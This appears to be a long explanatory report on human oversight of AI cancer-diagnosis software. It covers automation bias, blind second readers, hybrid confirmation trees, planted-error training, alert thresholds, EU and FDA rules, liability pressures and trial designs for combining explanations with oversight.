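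The reason comes from the patient's own answers, so she can notice if the chatbot has misunderstood her. Woodcock and colleagues tested similar reasons, including the sentence about what would have changed the advice, but measured only their effect on trust. Because the experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that reasons can also make wrong advice more convincing, this version avoids arguing that the cough is harmless.

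None of these studies tested a figure such as "2 in 1,000" on patients who had to decide about care. The nearest evidence is discouraging, since the lay people who saw the AI's confidence in its answer about an image still lost 14.6 points of accuracy when the AI was wrong. A count of patients may be easier to understand than a confidence figure, provided the developer has checked the count against real outcomes.

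The sentence "nobody has examined you" serves as a disclaimer, and Denecke and Gabarron couldn't isolate the effect of disclaimers. This one is at least more specific than telling people the chatbot isn't a doctor.

The date and the list of warning signs matter most if the advice is wrong, because they give the patient a reason to come back even if she believed it. Doctors call this a safety net. Woodcock and colleagues included safety-net advice in all their videos after people in a pilot said they expected it, so their experiment can't show what difference it makes.

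Researchers could test the whole message by randomly giving people either the bare instruction or the full explanation, with right advice for some and wrong advice for others. For safety, the wrong advice would have to be about invented patients. A good explanation would make more people question the wrong advice without sending many more of those given right advice for unnecessary scans. The researchers could then give real patients advice that a doctor had already approved, and check whether those who still had a cough on 3 March booked the appointment.

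## Setting up human oversight that can catch errors

Hospitals usually guard against wrong AI outputs by having a clinician who can reject them before they affect the patient. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls this clinician the "final filter", but warns that people don't always review AI output effectively or consistently. A radiologist who is allowed to overrule the software will correct its mistakes only if she can recognise them and nothing discourages her from acting.

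### What an overseer needs

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that overseers need the right information, the ability to notice and interpret it, and a workable way to intervene. For a cancer model, overseers need independent evidence, time, competence, authority and the freedom to disagree without penalty. A cancer clinic can easily lack any of these.

Independent evidence is information from outside the software that could show its output is wrong. A radiologist has the image and perhaps the patient's history. The surgeon and oncologist who later discuss the patient may have only a report in which the radiologist adopted the software's grade, in which case their agreement is not further evidence that the grade is correct.

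Radiologists have less time to check software's outputs when a hospital buys it to speed up reading and then gives each of them more cases. Lebovitz and colleagues observed breast radiologists who had under three minutes per case. Gaube, Langer and colleagues point out that productivity targets can make this worse by rewarding people who accept outputs quickly.

A competent overseer understands both the disease and how the tool fails. A doctor using the thyroid software in Copenhagen needed to know that its answer depended heavily on which ultrasound image she gave it. A family doctor who receives a five-year breast cancer risk can't check it against the mammogram.

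Clinicians can lose authority over a case before they see it. If the software sends a mammogram to one reader instead of two, that reader needs a way to ask for a second opinion. A family doctor who distrusts a low score needs a way to refer the patient anyway.

The penalty for disagreeing with the model can be a lawsuit, an unhappy patient or just extra paperwork. Removing that penalty helps only if the other conditions hold. In the earlier example of 1,000 skin lesions, the model was right in three out of four disagreements, so a reader who overruled it without good evidence would usually have been wrong.

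### Judging before or after seeing the output

If a radiologist has to enter a grade before the software shows its result, the result can't anchor her first judgement or cut her search short. The system should save that grade permanently so that auditors can use it.

There is little evidence that committing to a judgment first makes the final decision more accurate. In the Milan experiment, radiologists who had already graded a mammogram still gave up a correct grade for a wrong recommendation in about a third of readings. Xu and colleagues found no significant effect of order on accuracy among lay people or physicians. Committing first protects the radiologist's search from the software's influence, but not the decision that follows. It should therefore help most with cancers the software leaves unmarked, because a radiologist who has already found the tumour has a reason to doubt a blank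 result.

One drawback is that the reader has to look again whenever she and the software disagree. If that takes a minute and happens in ten of the day's 100 cases, it adds ten minutes. Another is that the software can't direct her attention during the first reading. It can still be used in the background to select which exams need two readers, as long as the worklist doesn't reveal its result.

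### A second reader who can't see the output

A second reader helps most when her mistakes differ from the first reader's. If both readers know the software marked nothing, they are more likely to miss the same tumour.

The eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues gives a rough idea of what blinding could add. On cancers the software missed, its readers had a median sensitivity of 71% alone and 39% with the software. If readers made their mistakes independently and someone followed up every suspicion, the results would be:

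| Readers | Found, per 100 cancers the software missed |
|---|---|
| One, who sees the output | 39 |
| Two, who both see it | 63 |
| Two, one of whom sees it | 82 |
| Two, neither of whom sees it | 92 |

The real gains would be smaller, because faint tumours are hard for everyone and the test set contained unusually many cancers.

Most of the extra work in a blind second reading comes from adding the reader, not from blinding her. If 10,000 women were screened with Transpara at its strict setting, about 9,650 exams would not be labeled "elevated", and about 12 of those would contain a cancer. On the figures above, a blind second reading of those 9,650 exams would find about five more cancers than one reader using the software. At 30 seconds an exam, it would take about 80 hours, or 16 hours per extra cancer. A second reader who could see the software's output would take as long and find only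 about three extra cancers.

A service that copies MASAI's use of a single reader for lower-risk exams gives up the safeguard of a blind second reading for most women. The trial still found more cancers overall, so giving up this safeguard doesn't necessarily make screening unsafe. A service could keep blind second readings for groups in which the software performs worst.

### Settling disagreements

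When two readers disagree, or a reader disagrees with the software, another person can decide. The hybrid confirmation tree, for example, adds a second person only when the first disagrees with the model. Ideally, the person deciding should not know which opinion came from the software.

In the skin-lesion example, the readers and the model disagreed on 200 lesions, and readers who saw the advice ended up right on 140 of them. An arbiter who was right on 160 would raise the total number of right answers from 890 to 910. This would take 200 extra readings, or ten for each additional right answer. The arbiter couldn't help with the 50 lesions that both the reader and the model got wrong, because she would be sent only the lesions on which they disagreed.

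Arbitration therefore works only if people record their disagreement before they defer. If a radiologist sees the software's grade first and adopts it, the case looks like agreement and never reaches the arbiter. The arbiter can also make mistakes. In the German PRAIM study, colleagues discussed a case after a radiologist accepted a warning. About half of the women whose cases were discussed this way were not recalled, and it isn't yet known how many of them had cancer.

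Adding people can also make each person feel less responsible. When Gaube, Langer and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found this risk in an arrangement with two official overseers. A radiologist may likewise search less carefully if she expects a colleague to settle the hard cases.

### Prompts that force reflection

A prompt can make a clinician pause before accepting an output, for example by asking her to name a finding that supports her decision. It should also ask for evidence against the output. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, an article on AI in breast imaging, warns that AI may encourage radiologists to look for confirmation of its diagnosis. A prompt that asks only for supporting evidence could strengthen that habit.

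The timing of the prompt determines which errors it can catch. PRAIM's warnings, for instance, could help catch a cancer that a radiologist had dismissed against the software's advice, but not one she had missed because she trusted a "normal" tag. If users have to give a reason only when they disagree with a system, agreeing is quicker.

There is little direct evidence that prompts reduce harmful deference in cancer diagnosis. Residents in the Ankara experiment had to rate their trust in every estimate, but no group worked without this rating, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

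A ten-second prompt on every case would take a radiologist who reads 100 cases a day about 17 minutes. Showing the prompt only when she changes her grade to match the software would take far less time, and she would be less likely to click through it automatically. But the prompt would not appear for cancers she never noticed, because she would have no grade to change.

### Withholding outputs

Software can withhold output that is likely to mislead. Some cases are easy to define in advance. For instance, Clairity's tests did not demonstrate that Allix5 works in women with breast implants, so a clinic could withhold its score for them. In other cases, the software has to estimate its chance of being wrong.

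*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which clinicians decided how to treat simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, using a model's separate predictions for three possible causes. The researchers withheld potentially harmful predictions and told the clinicians that the model had abstained. This reduced the harm from wrong predictions overall but made clinicians more likely to leave out a treatment the patient needed.

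This result is worrying for cancer care, where the equivalent error is sending home a patient with a tumour. When the model abstains, the display should say "not analysed" and give the reason, so that nobody mistakes a missing prediction for a negative result. But the clinicians in the experiment knew that the model had abstained and still undertreated patients, so a label may not be enough. Sending these cases to a second reader would be safer.

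The experiment also assumed that someone could identify the harmful predictions. A real filter would withhold some correct predictions too. In the skin-lesion example, withholding a wrong prediction raises the readers' accuracy on that lesion from 20% to 50%, while withholding a correct one lowers it from about 97% to 83%. The filter improves average accuracy only if more than about 31% of the predictions it withholds are wrong.

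### Choosing an alert threshold

A hospital can also change how suspicious an exam must be before the software flags it. With Transpara's test results and 60 cancers among 10,000 women, three possible settings look like this:

| Specificity | Cancers flagged | Cancers not flagged | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58 | 2 | 2,982 |
| 80% | 57 | 3 | 1,988 |
| 97% | 48 | 12 | 298 |

Lowering the software's specificity from 97% to 80% flags about nine more cancers, which matters because clinicians are bad at finding tumours the software has missed. It also adds about 1,690 false flags, and radiologists who see many false flags may start to dismiss the true ones.

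Suppose that radiologists act on 90% of flagged cancers at the strict setting and find 39% of unflagged cancers at either setting. They will find more cancers at the lower threshold only if they still act on at least 82% of the flagged cancers. A hospital should therefore measure how its radiologists respond at each setting, because the manufacturer's sensitivity figures don't account for ignored flags.

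### Training with planted errors

Ordinary training warns clinicians that AI makes mistakes, but this warning doesn't seem to protect them much. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong recommendations misled the physicians although they had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, reports that clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even when they had been told the system was unreliable.

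Planted errors give people practice at catching the software's mistakes. A hospital can add old exams with known outcomes to a radiologist's list, including some that the software got wrong. After she enters her decision, the system tells her that the exam was a test and shows her anything she missed. Without these tests, she would rarely see a cancer the software had missed, and might not learn about it for years.

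If one in every 100 exams were planted, a radiologist who reads 100 a day would spend less than three minutes a day on planted exams. If each contained a cancer the software had missed, she would have read 50 such exams after ten weeks. The hospital could also use her results to estimate roughly how often she finds these cancers, but it could measure how much the software influences her only if she graded some of the exams without it.

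The main risk of planting known cancer cases among a radiologist's exams is that she becomes too suspicious. The planted cases make cancer seem more common than it is, so she may recall more healthy women. The hospital should also plant exams that the software wrongly flagged, and check her recall rate on real patients.

It is uncertain whether this training works. When Chen and colleagues showed radiologists how their changes of mind had turned out, the radiologists' accuracy with the model stayed about the same, though the researchers also changed the timing of the model's answer. A fair trial would randomly assign radiologists to training with or without planted errors, then test both groups several months later on mistakes they hadn't seen.

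### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which usually include cancer-detection software. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides the system must enable overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the output too much, which the article calls automation bias.

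Hospitals have a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*.

None of these duties applies to cancer software yet. A 2026 European Union amendment moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Models already on the market by then can stay in use without meeting the new requirements until their design changes significantly. This could exempt an old product for years, although companies often change their cancer software, as Vara did during PRAIM.

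The rules could change again before 2028. In December 2025, the Commission proposed making the EU's medical device rules the main framework for AI in medical devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

In January 2026, the US FDA issued guidance on which decision-support programs don't count as medical devices. To be exempt, a program must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the program. The FDA considers such a review impossible for urgent decisions, because she is unlikely to have time for it.

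Software that analyses a medical image counts as a device, however well it explains its output. A program that drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings can avoid that classification if the radiologist reviews and finalises the draft, but one that finds or measures a nodule itself can't. So the test of independent review mainly applies to software whose inputs a clinician can read. An opaque mammogram model has to go through the FDA's device process, and this guidance gives no instructions for overseeing it.

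### Does a duty to oversee make patients safer?

A hospital could comply with an oversight rule by giving radiologists a course on automation bias and an override button, but they might still accept the same wrong outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider can explain the risk, but the hospital controls parts of the context, such as how many exams a radiologist reads in an hour.

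When a system identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. It has no equivalent rule for cancer diagnoses.

Some critics think oversight rules can do harm by making faulty tools seem acceptable. A regulator might approve a model that misses too many cancers, reasoning that a doctor will check its output. But nobody has shown that doctors can find the cancers the model misses. If a doctor misses one too, she takes the blame and the model stays in use. Gaube, Langer and colleagues call this an illusion of control, in which people have "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

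This is a good objection to treating oversight as proof of safety, but not to having oversight. Clinicians catch some mistakes, and a model can improve care even if they catch few. Regulators could answer much of the objection by requiring companies to test the model together with the people who will oversee it, under a normal workload, and to report how many of the model's errors those people corrected.

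### How liability encourages agreement

Doctors may also agree with AI because disagreeing looks worse in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) describes mock-jury research published in 2025, in which more than 1,300 people judged cases where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had correctly flagged the problem, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case.

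For comparison, Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that in the brain case, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description didn't mention AI, and 50% did when the AI had missed the bleed too. A radiologist was therefore much less likely to be blamed if the AI had also missed the bleed than if it had caught it.

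This gives radiologists a reason to accept the software's flags even when they think it is wrong. Bernstein, who led the research, worries that they will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves. But accepting more flags isn't always a mistake. In the skin-lesion example, when a missed cancer counted as much as ten false alarms, the best policy was to let the model add suspicions but never remove them. The protection a radiologist gets when the software flags nothing is more harmful, because it makes missing a tumour less risky for her but not for the patient.

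Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share of jurors who sided with the patient fell from half to a third if they knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

Reading the scan before seeing the AI's output may also help. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI flagged. When she read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. When she had also read it beforehand without the AI, 52.9% did. She made the same mistake in both versions, so the study measured blame, not accuracy. Still, a hospital can ask radiologists to judge first without exposing them to more legal risk, at least in cases like this one.

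Real jurors hear from expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another, which could change these results. In Germany, courts rely heavily on experts they appoint themselves. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, therefore tested German physicians as well as members of the public in both countries. Their 2,808 participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after her doctor chose a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy. They rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same choice:

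| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

For both doses, every group rated the doctor as more reasonable when the AI had agreed with her. Four of the six differences were statistically significant, but all were smaller than one point. The study concerned treatment, so it can't show how the same people would judge a missed tumour. It suggests, though, that relying on medical experts instead of lay jurors wouldn't remove the pressure to agree with the AI.

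Doctors' beliefs about the law may affect them more than the law itself. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten physicians about a hypothetical AI system that recommended drug doses. The physicians thought their own clinical judgement was still the best protection for patients and themselves, but worried that they or their colleagues would default to the AI in a busy hospital. Mansi and Riedl point out that a doctor who expects blame for overruling the AI may follow it against her judgement, while one who expects blame whatever she does may ignore it.

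Record-keeping adds to the problem. *Radiologist burnout* reports that over 52% of breast radiologists surveyed named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, and that some institutions permanently keep the AI's findings on the images. Hospitals need such records to find out whether staff defer too much to the AI, but a patient's lawyer could use them to show that a radiologist rejected a correct flag. She would have a better defence if the records also included her reason for rejecting it and the tool's error rate.

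Bettelheim also reports that the American Medical Association has called for laws to protect clinicians when AI products harm patients. If such a law protected doctors only when they followed the AI, it would give them another reason to defer to the AI.

### How patients judge a radiologist who disagrees

Patients may also penalise disagreement, but mainly in one direction. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay and colleagues (2025) asked 1,606 US adults to imagine that a lung cancer screening scan had found a nodule. Participants read a report from a radiologist alone, or from a radiologist and an AI that agreed or disagreed. The two options were an immediate further scan, which was the cautious one, and a repeat scan in six months.

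| Report | Agreement with the radiologist (1–6) | Chose the radiologist's option |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 4.57 | 63.0% |
| AI agreed | 4.55 | 63.3% |
| Radiologist recommended more testing than the AI | 4.63 | 64.5% |
| Radiologist recommended less testing than the AI | 4.01 | 47.9% |

Participants also gave the radiologist who recommended less testing a lower rating as a provider, 6.82 out of 10 compared with about 7.5 in the other groups. The effect was strongest among people who generally prefer to do everything possible about their health. People who prefer less treatment didn't rate her higher for recommending less.

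The participants weren't necessarily giving the AI too much weight. The AI had measured the nodule at 9 mm and put the cancer risk at 5–15%, while the radiologist had measured 7 mm and put the risk at 1–2%. Someone who can't tell which measurement is right has a good reason to want another scan. The report included no reason for the radiologist's disagreement. Because no group saw two radiologists disagree, we can't tell from the experiment whether patients would have reacted differently to a human second opinion.

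A radiologist who expects this reaction may order the scan even though she still thinks the nodule is low-risk. If an audit compared only her grades with the software's, she would appear to have kept her own judgement, even though the software had changed the patient's care.

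## Testing explanations and oversight together

Separate trials of explanations and second readers can't show whether their benefits add up when a hospital uses both, because an explanation may also change what the second reader does. Suppose the software wrongly calls a breast mass benign and explains that its edge is smooth. A second reader who checks the edge and sees that it is spiky will catch the mistake, but one who is convinced by the explanation, as the first reader was, will approve the wrong result.

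An explanation might also help in cases that oversight misses. Some procedures bring in another person only when someone disagrees with the model, so they miss cases where both are wrong. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of how people understand radiology reports, some participants who were wrong on their own moved to the right answer after seeing the explanation for the AI's answer, which was also wrong.

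Whether an explanation helps people or merely persuades them probably depends on how easy it is to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulation by chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. It also cites an experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three procedures meant to make people think before accepting the AI's recommendation all failed to reduce bias. A hospital therefore can't assume that explanations or human oversight will work as well in its clinic as they did in a trial elsewhere.

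### A trial with four groups

Researchers could test the combination by randomly assigning radiologists to four groups: neither remedy, explanations only, oversight only, or both. All four groups would read the same mammograms with the same software outputs, including planted errors, some of which should be cancers that the software leaves unmarked. In the oversight groups, a second reader would review every decision before it became final. In the group with both remedies, she would also see the explanations, so that researchers can tell whether she finds them persuasive.

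These invented results show how often the final decision is right when the software is wrong:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **No oversight** | 40% | 45% |
| **Oversight** | 60% | 62% |

Explanations add 5 points without oversight but only 2 points with it. The difference between those two effects is the interaction:

(62 − 60) − (45 − 40) = −3 points

Together the remedies raise accuracy by 22 points, 3 fewer than the 25 their separate effects add up to, so the interaction is −3 points. Adding explanations to oversight still helps, because the group with both has the highest accuracy, 62%. But if explanations had led second readers to accept more mistakes, that group might have scored 55%. The interaction would then be −10 points, and the hospital would do better with oversight alone. Separate trials would show the same gains in both cases, 5 points from explanations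 and 20 from oversight.

An interaction of −3 points doesn't show that explanations made second readers less careful. Without oversight, explanations prevent 5 of every 60 errors, or about 8%. If they also prevented 8% of the 40 errors that remain with oversight, accuracy would be 63.3% and the interaction would be −1.7 points. So more than half of the 3-point shortfall arises because oversight leaves fewer errors for explanations to prevent.

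### Why interactions need large samples

The interaction combines the four percentages, each of which has its own random error. With 200 wrong-advice readings in each group, the interaction's margin of error would be about ±14 points, so a result of −3 points would be compatible with either a large benefit or a large loss.

A trial would need about 8,400 wrong-advice readings per group, or 33,600 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point interaction. That total is four times what it takes to detect a 3-point difference between two groups. Fewer than 100 readings per group would be enough to detect the 20-point effect of oversight alone. These figures apply to independent readings, so a trial in which a few radiologists supply most of the readings would usually need more.

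A hospital that already has oversight can more easily test whether adding explanations would make that oversight much worse. If the true effect of explanations is a 2-point gain, about 760 readings per group in which the model's advice is wrong would give an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than 5 points.

### Cases where the software is right

A trial must also report what happens when the software is right, because an overseer can overturn correct decisions. The next table adds invented figures for those cases and works out overall accuracy for two error rates:

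| Group | Software wrong | Software right | Overall, if 30% of outputs are wrong | Overall, if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 95% | 78.5% | 89.5% |
| Explanations | 45% | 97% | 81.4% | 91.8% |
| Oversight | 60% | 92% | 82.4% | 88.8% |
| Both | 62% | 93% | 83.7% | 89.9% |

In a trial where 30% of the model's outputs are wrong, combining explanations with oversight gives the most accurate decisions. In a clinic where only 10% are wrong, explanations alone are more accurate than the combination, and oversight alone is slightly less accurate than using neither. The ranking could change again if a missed cancer counts for more than a false alarm.

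The lung-lesion study by Senoner and colleagues, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), shows why right and wrong predictions need separate figures. Heat maps raised radiologists' average accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8% because the radiologists followed more of the right predictions (82.1% with heat maps, 72.4% without). But they overruled fewer of the wrong ones (50.8% with heat maps, 57.7% without). This contradicts Hatherley and colleagues, whose defence of explanations credited heat maps with helping radiologists to overrule wrong predictions.

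### What patients think of the combination

Some experiments have varied explanations and human involvement together but measured only people's opinions. Guo and Chen (2025), in *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, had 249 undergraduates in China imagine being the patient in an online consultation about AIDS or heart disease. They told participants that they were consulting an AI, an AI working with a doctor, or a doctor. Each participant read a short version of the consultation without an explanation, then a longer one that gave the reasons for the diagnosis and treatment.

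Participants rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to accept the diagnosis and follow the advice. The average was 4.34 for the AI, 4.39 for the AI with a doctor and 4.78 for the doctor alone. Adding a doctor to the AI made almost no difference. The explanation raised the average from 4.07 to 4.94. The combination of source and explanation mattered only for perceived empathy, which was highest when a doctor gave the explanation.

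These are patients' evaluations, and they don't show whether the combination is safe. The experiment didn't test whether participants could recognise a wrong diagnosis, and no doctor actually checked anything. Everyone also read the explained version second, so some of the increase may have come from reading more about the case.

In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 570 people in Germany to imagine eye examinations in which AI either highlighted features in the images or also suggested a diagnosis. When the doctor looked at the AI's output and the images together, participants trusted the decision less if the AI suggested a diagnosis. This difference disappeared when the doctor assessed the images herself first. The timing didn't significantly change how suggesting a diagnosis affected participants'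 willingness to follow the advice.

In *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues, 2025), 292 participants, mostly medical students, read about an invented tool for predicting sepsis. Explanations raised their trust in the tool but also made them feel that it threatened their professional role. Requiring a signature for decisions based on the tool increased that feeling too. The experiment didn't measure whether either feature would help participants catch an error.

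### Trials that measured clinicians' accuracy

Very few trials have tested explanations and an oversight step in combination and measured accuracy. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), an Italian study of knee scans, comes closest to the four-group design. Twelve radiologists each read 240 scans with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. For half of the scans, they had to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. Half of the scans in each condition came with a heat map.

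The researchers also had 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 heart traces with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Half judged the traces before seeing the AI's answers, and the other half saw the answers first. Everyone saw a written explanation at the end, so the researchers tested its effect by comparing readers before and after they saw it, rather than comparing randomised groups.

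Across the two studies, explanations either had no effect on accuracy or reduced it, and readers were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer first than when they judged first. A hospital that required an independent first judgement would hope that judging first made readers more accurate. But the heart-trace AI was considerably more accurate than the average reader, so anything that made readers follow it more could raise their average accuracy, even if they also copied more of its mistakes.

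The knee study was also too small to measure an interaction on wrong advice. Each radiologist read 60 scans in each of the four conditions, and the advice would have been wrong for about 12 of each 60. That makes about 144 wrong-advice readings per condition, so an interaction would have to be at least about 16 points to be distinguishable from chance.

*Painting the black box white* (Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues, 2022), a further analysis of the heart-trace data, found that readers who rated the explanations more highly also changed their diagnoses more often. Yet they didn't rate correct explanations significantly higher than wrong or irrelevant ones. An overseer who judges an explanation by how good it seems may therefore approve a mistake.

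The skin-image experiments by Xu and colleagues also varied both factors, and the order of judging made no significant difference to accuracy. In all of these studies, the only oversight was a person's own first judgement. None gave the explanation to a second person whose job was to catch errors, and no published trial appears to have done so for cancer.

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested oversight by a second reader but did not test explanations. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after a first reading by either a colleague or an AI. They could see the first reader's marks and, for half of the cases, knew whether a person or an AI had made them. The study counted each breast separately, and the radiologists corrected 193 of the first reader's 394 false alarms (49%) but found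 only 20 of the 52 cancers the first reader had missed (38%). They also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had found.

Radiologists doing the second reading had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first reading if that reading came from the AI. They also made more corrections when they knew who had done the first reading. They were therefore fairly sceptical of the AI, but an explanation might have made them less so. A fifth group of mammograms, with the AI's reasons displayed beside its marks, would have tested this.

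*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* crossed several explanation formats with system reliability, not with oversight. It found no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy, but with only 22 physicians it could easily have missed one.

### A second person who settles disagreements

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) directly compared an oversight procedure with AI advice with explanations. In their procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer.

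For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the tree's accuracy follows from the accuracy of its parts. Suppose that each person is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The final answer can be right in three ways:

- The person and the AI are both right: 0.8 × 0.9 = 72.0%
- The person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 6.4%
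- The person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 14.4%

These add up to 92.8%, compared with 90% for the AI alone and 89.6% for a majority vote of three people. The hospital needs the second person only when the first disagrees with the AI, which happens in 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26% of cases.

The tree does better than one person working alone only when the AI is right, getting 96% of those cases right instead of 80%. When the AI is wrong, the tree gives the right answer only if both people are right, which happens in 64% of those cases, while one person alone would be right in 80%. Replacing one person with the tree can therefore raise overall accuracy while letting more of the AI's mistakes reach patients, even though neither person has deferred to the AI.

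The same pattern appeared in real data. Berger and colleagues combined existing answers from ten datasets, two of them on skin cancer, to work out what the tree would have decided. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten, by 4.5 points on average, although some of the differences could be due to chance. It did 10.4 points better than people with advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong.

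The way the two methods resolved disagreements explains this. When people saw correct advice that contradicted them, they adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the tree's second person sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. But when the advice was wrong, people who saw it kept their own right answer 80% of the time, while the second person sided against the AI in only 47% of cases. She hadn't seen the AI's answer, so she wasn't deferring to it, but cases that mislead an AI tend to mislead people too.

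### The comparison with explained advice

Four of the datasets included explanations, in 16 versions. Berger and colleagues found that the tree was more accurate than explained advice in 11 versions, about equal in two and worse in three. But the margin of error for the difference excluded zero in only four of the 11, and in three of those four, people had seen an explanation without the AI's answer.

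The fourth is the most relevant to cancer. It uses the melanoma study by Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, in which explanations had added little to the AI's diagnosis. The tree was about 3 points more accurate than dermatologists with explained advice, and needed a second dermatologist in about a third of cases. This is reasonable evidence that separate judgements give better average accuracy than explained advice, but it doesn't show that the tree would reduce harm from the AI's mistakes.

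The three versions in which the tree did worse came from a task where people spotted fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51% of the time, so a second person could do little better than guess. A clinic would have the same problem if it asked a family doctor to settle disagreements about a mammogram.

The comparison includes only three of the four groups in the ideal trial: advice alone, explained advice, and oversight without explanations. Nobody yet knows whether showing the AI's reasons to the person who breaks the tie would help. It might let her reject more of the AI's mistakes, but she would no longer be judging independently.

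### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

The figure of 92.8% depends on independent errors, which are unlikely when everyone looks at the same image. The next table keeps each person at 80% accuracy and the AI at 90%, but changes how much their errors overlap. The figures are for 1,000 cases:

| Errors | First person and AI both right | Both wrong | Disagreements | Disagreements settled correctly | Final answers right |
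|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 720 | 20 | 260 | 208 | 928 |
| First person and AI share some errors | 760 | 60 | 180 | 144 | 904 |
| The two people also share some errors | 760 | 60 | 180 | 118 | 878 |

In the second row, the first person and the AI are both wrong on 60 cases instead of 20. The tree accepts all 60 mistakes without consulting anyone else, and its advantage over the AI alone nearly disappears. In the last row, the second person is right on 85% of the cases the first person got right but only 60% of those the first person got wrong. The tree is less accurate than the AI alone in this row.

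The second person also has less to do, because disagreements fall from 260 to 180. A hospital that looked only at workload might see this as an improvement, even though disagreements fall because more mistakes go unchallenged.

In an earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), Berger and colleagues found that the tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three people but less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets they studied, including two on skin cancer. Their formulas predict that the tree will do worse than the AI alone when people and the AI share errors. Before adopting the tree, a hospital could run its software on past cases that two radiologists had read separately, and count how often the software and both radiologists made the same mistake.

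### A checklist for safety claims

A company or hospital may say that explanations plus oversight have made a cancer tool safe. These checks can help a reader judge that claim:

1. Find out exactly what the overseer did. She should have had evidence of her own and the power to change the decision. Check whether she saw the software's answer and its explanation before she judged.

2. Look for all four groups. If the trial compared both remedies only with neither, oversight may have produced the whole benefit and the explanations may have reduced it.

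3. Check that the test included the software's real mistakes, especially cancers it left unmarked. A test made up only of false marks can't show whether the overseer finds missed tumours.

4. Ask for the accuracy of final decisions in each group, separately for right and wrong outputs. Higher trust or satisfaction is not evidence of safety, and neither is a high rate of agreement.

5. Count the wrong-advice readings and the people who made them. If there were only a few dozen, "no significant interaction" tells the reader almost nothing about whether explanations persuaded the overseer.

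6. Compare the combination with the clinician alone and the model alone. In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026), a reanalysis of six clinical settings, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone in every one. A combination that loses to the model may still be worth having if it prevents more of the most harmful errors, but the company should show that it does.

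7. Recalculate the result with the clinic's own error rate and its own view of how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. Then add the cost of the extra readings.

8. Check whether the overseers worked at a normal pace and for long enough to get used to the tool. If they didn't, ask the hospital to measure how many of the software's mistakes they catch after several months of ordinary use.
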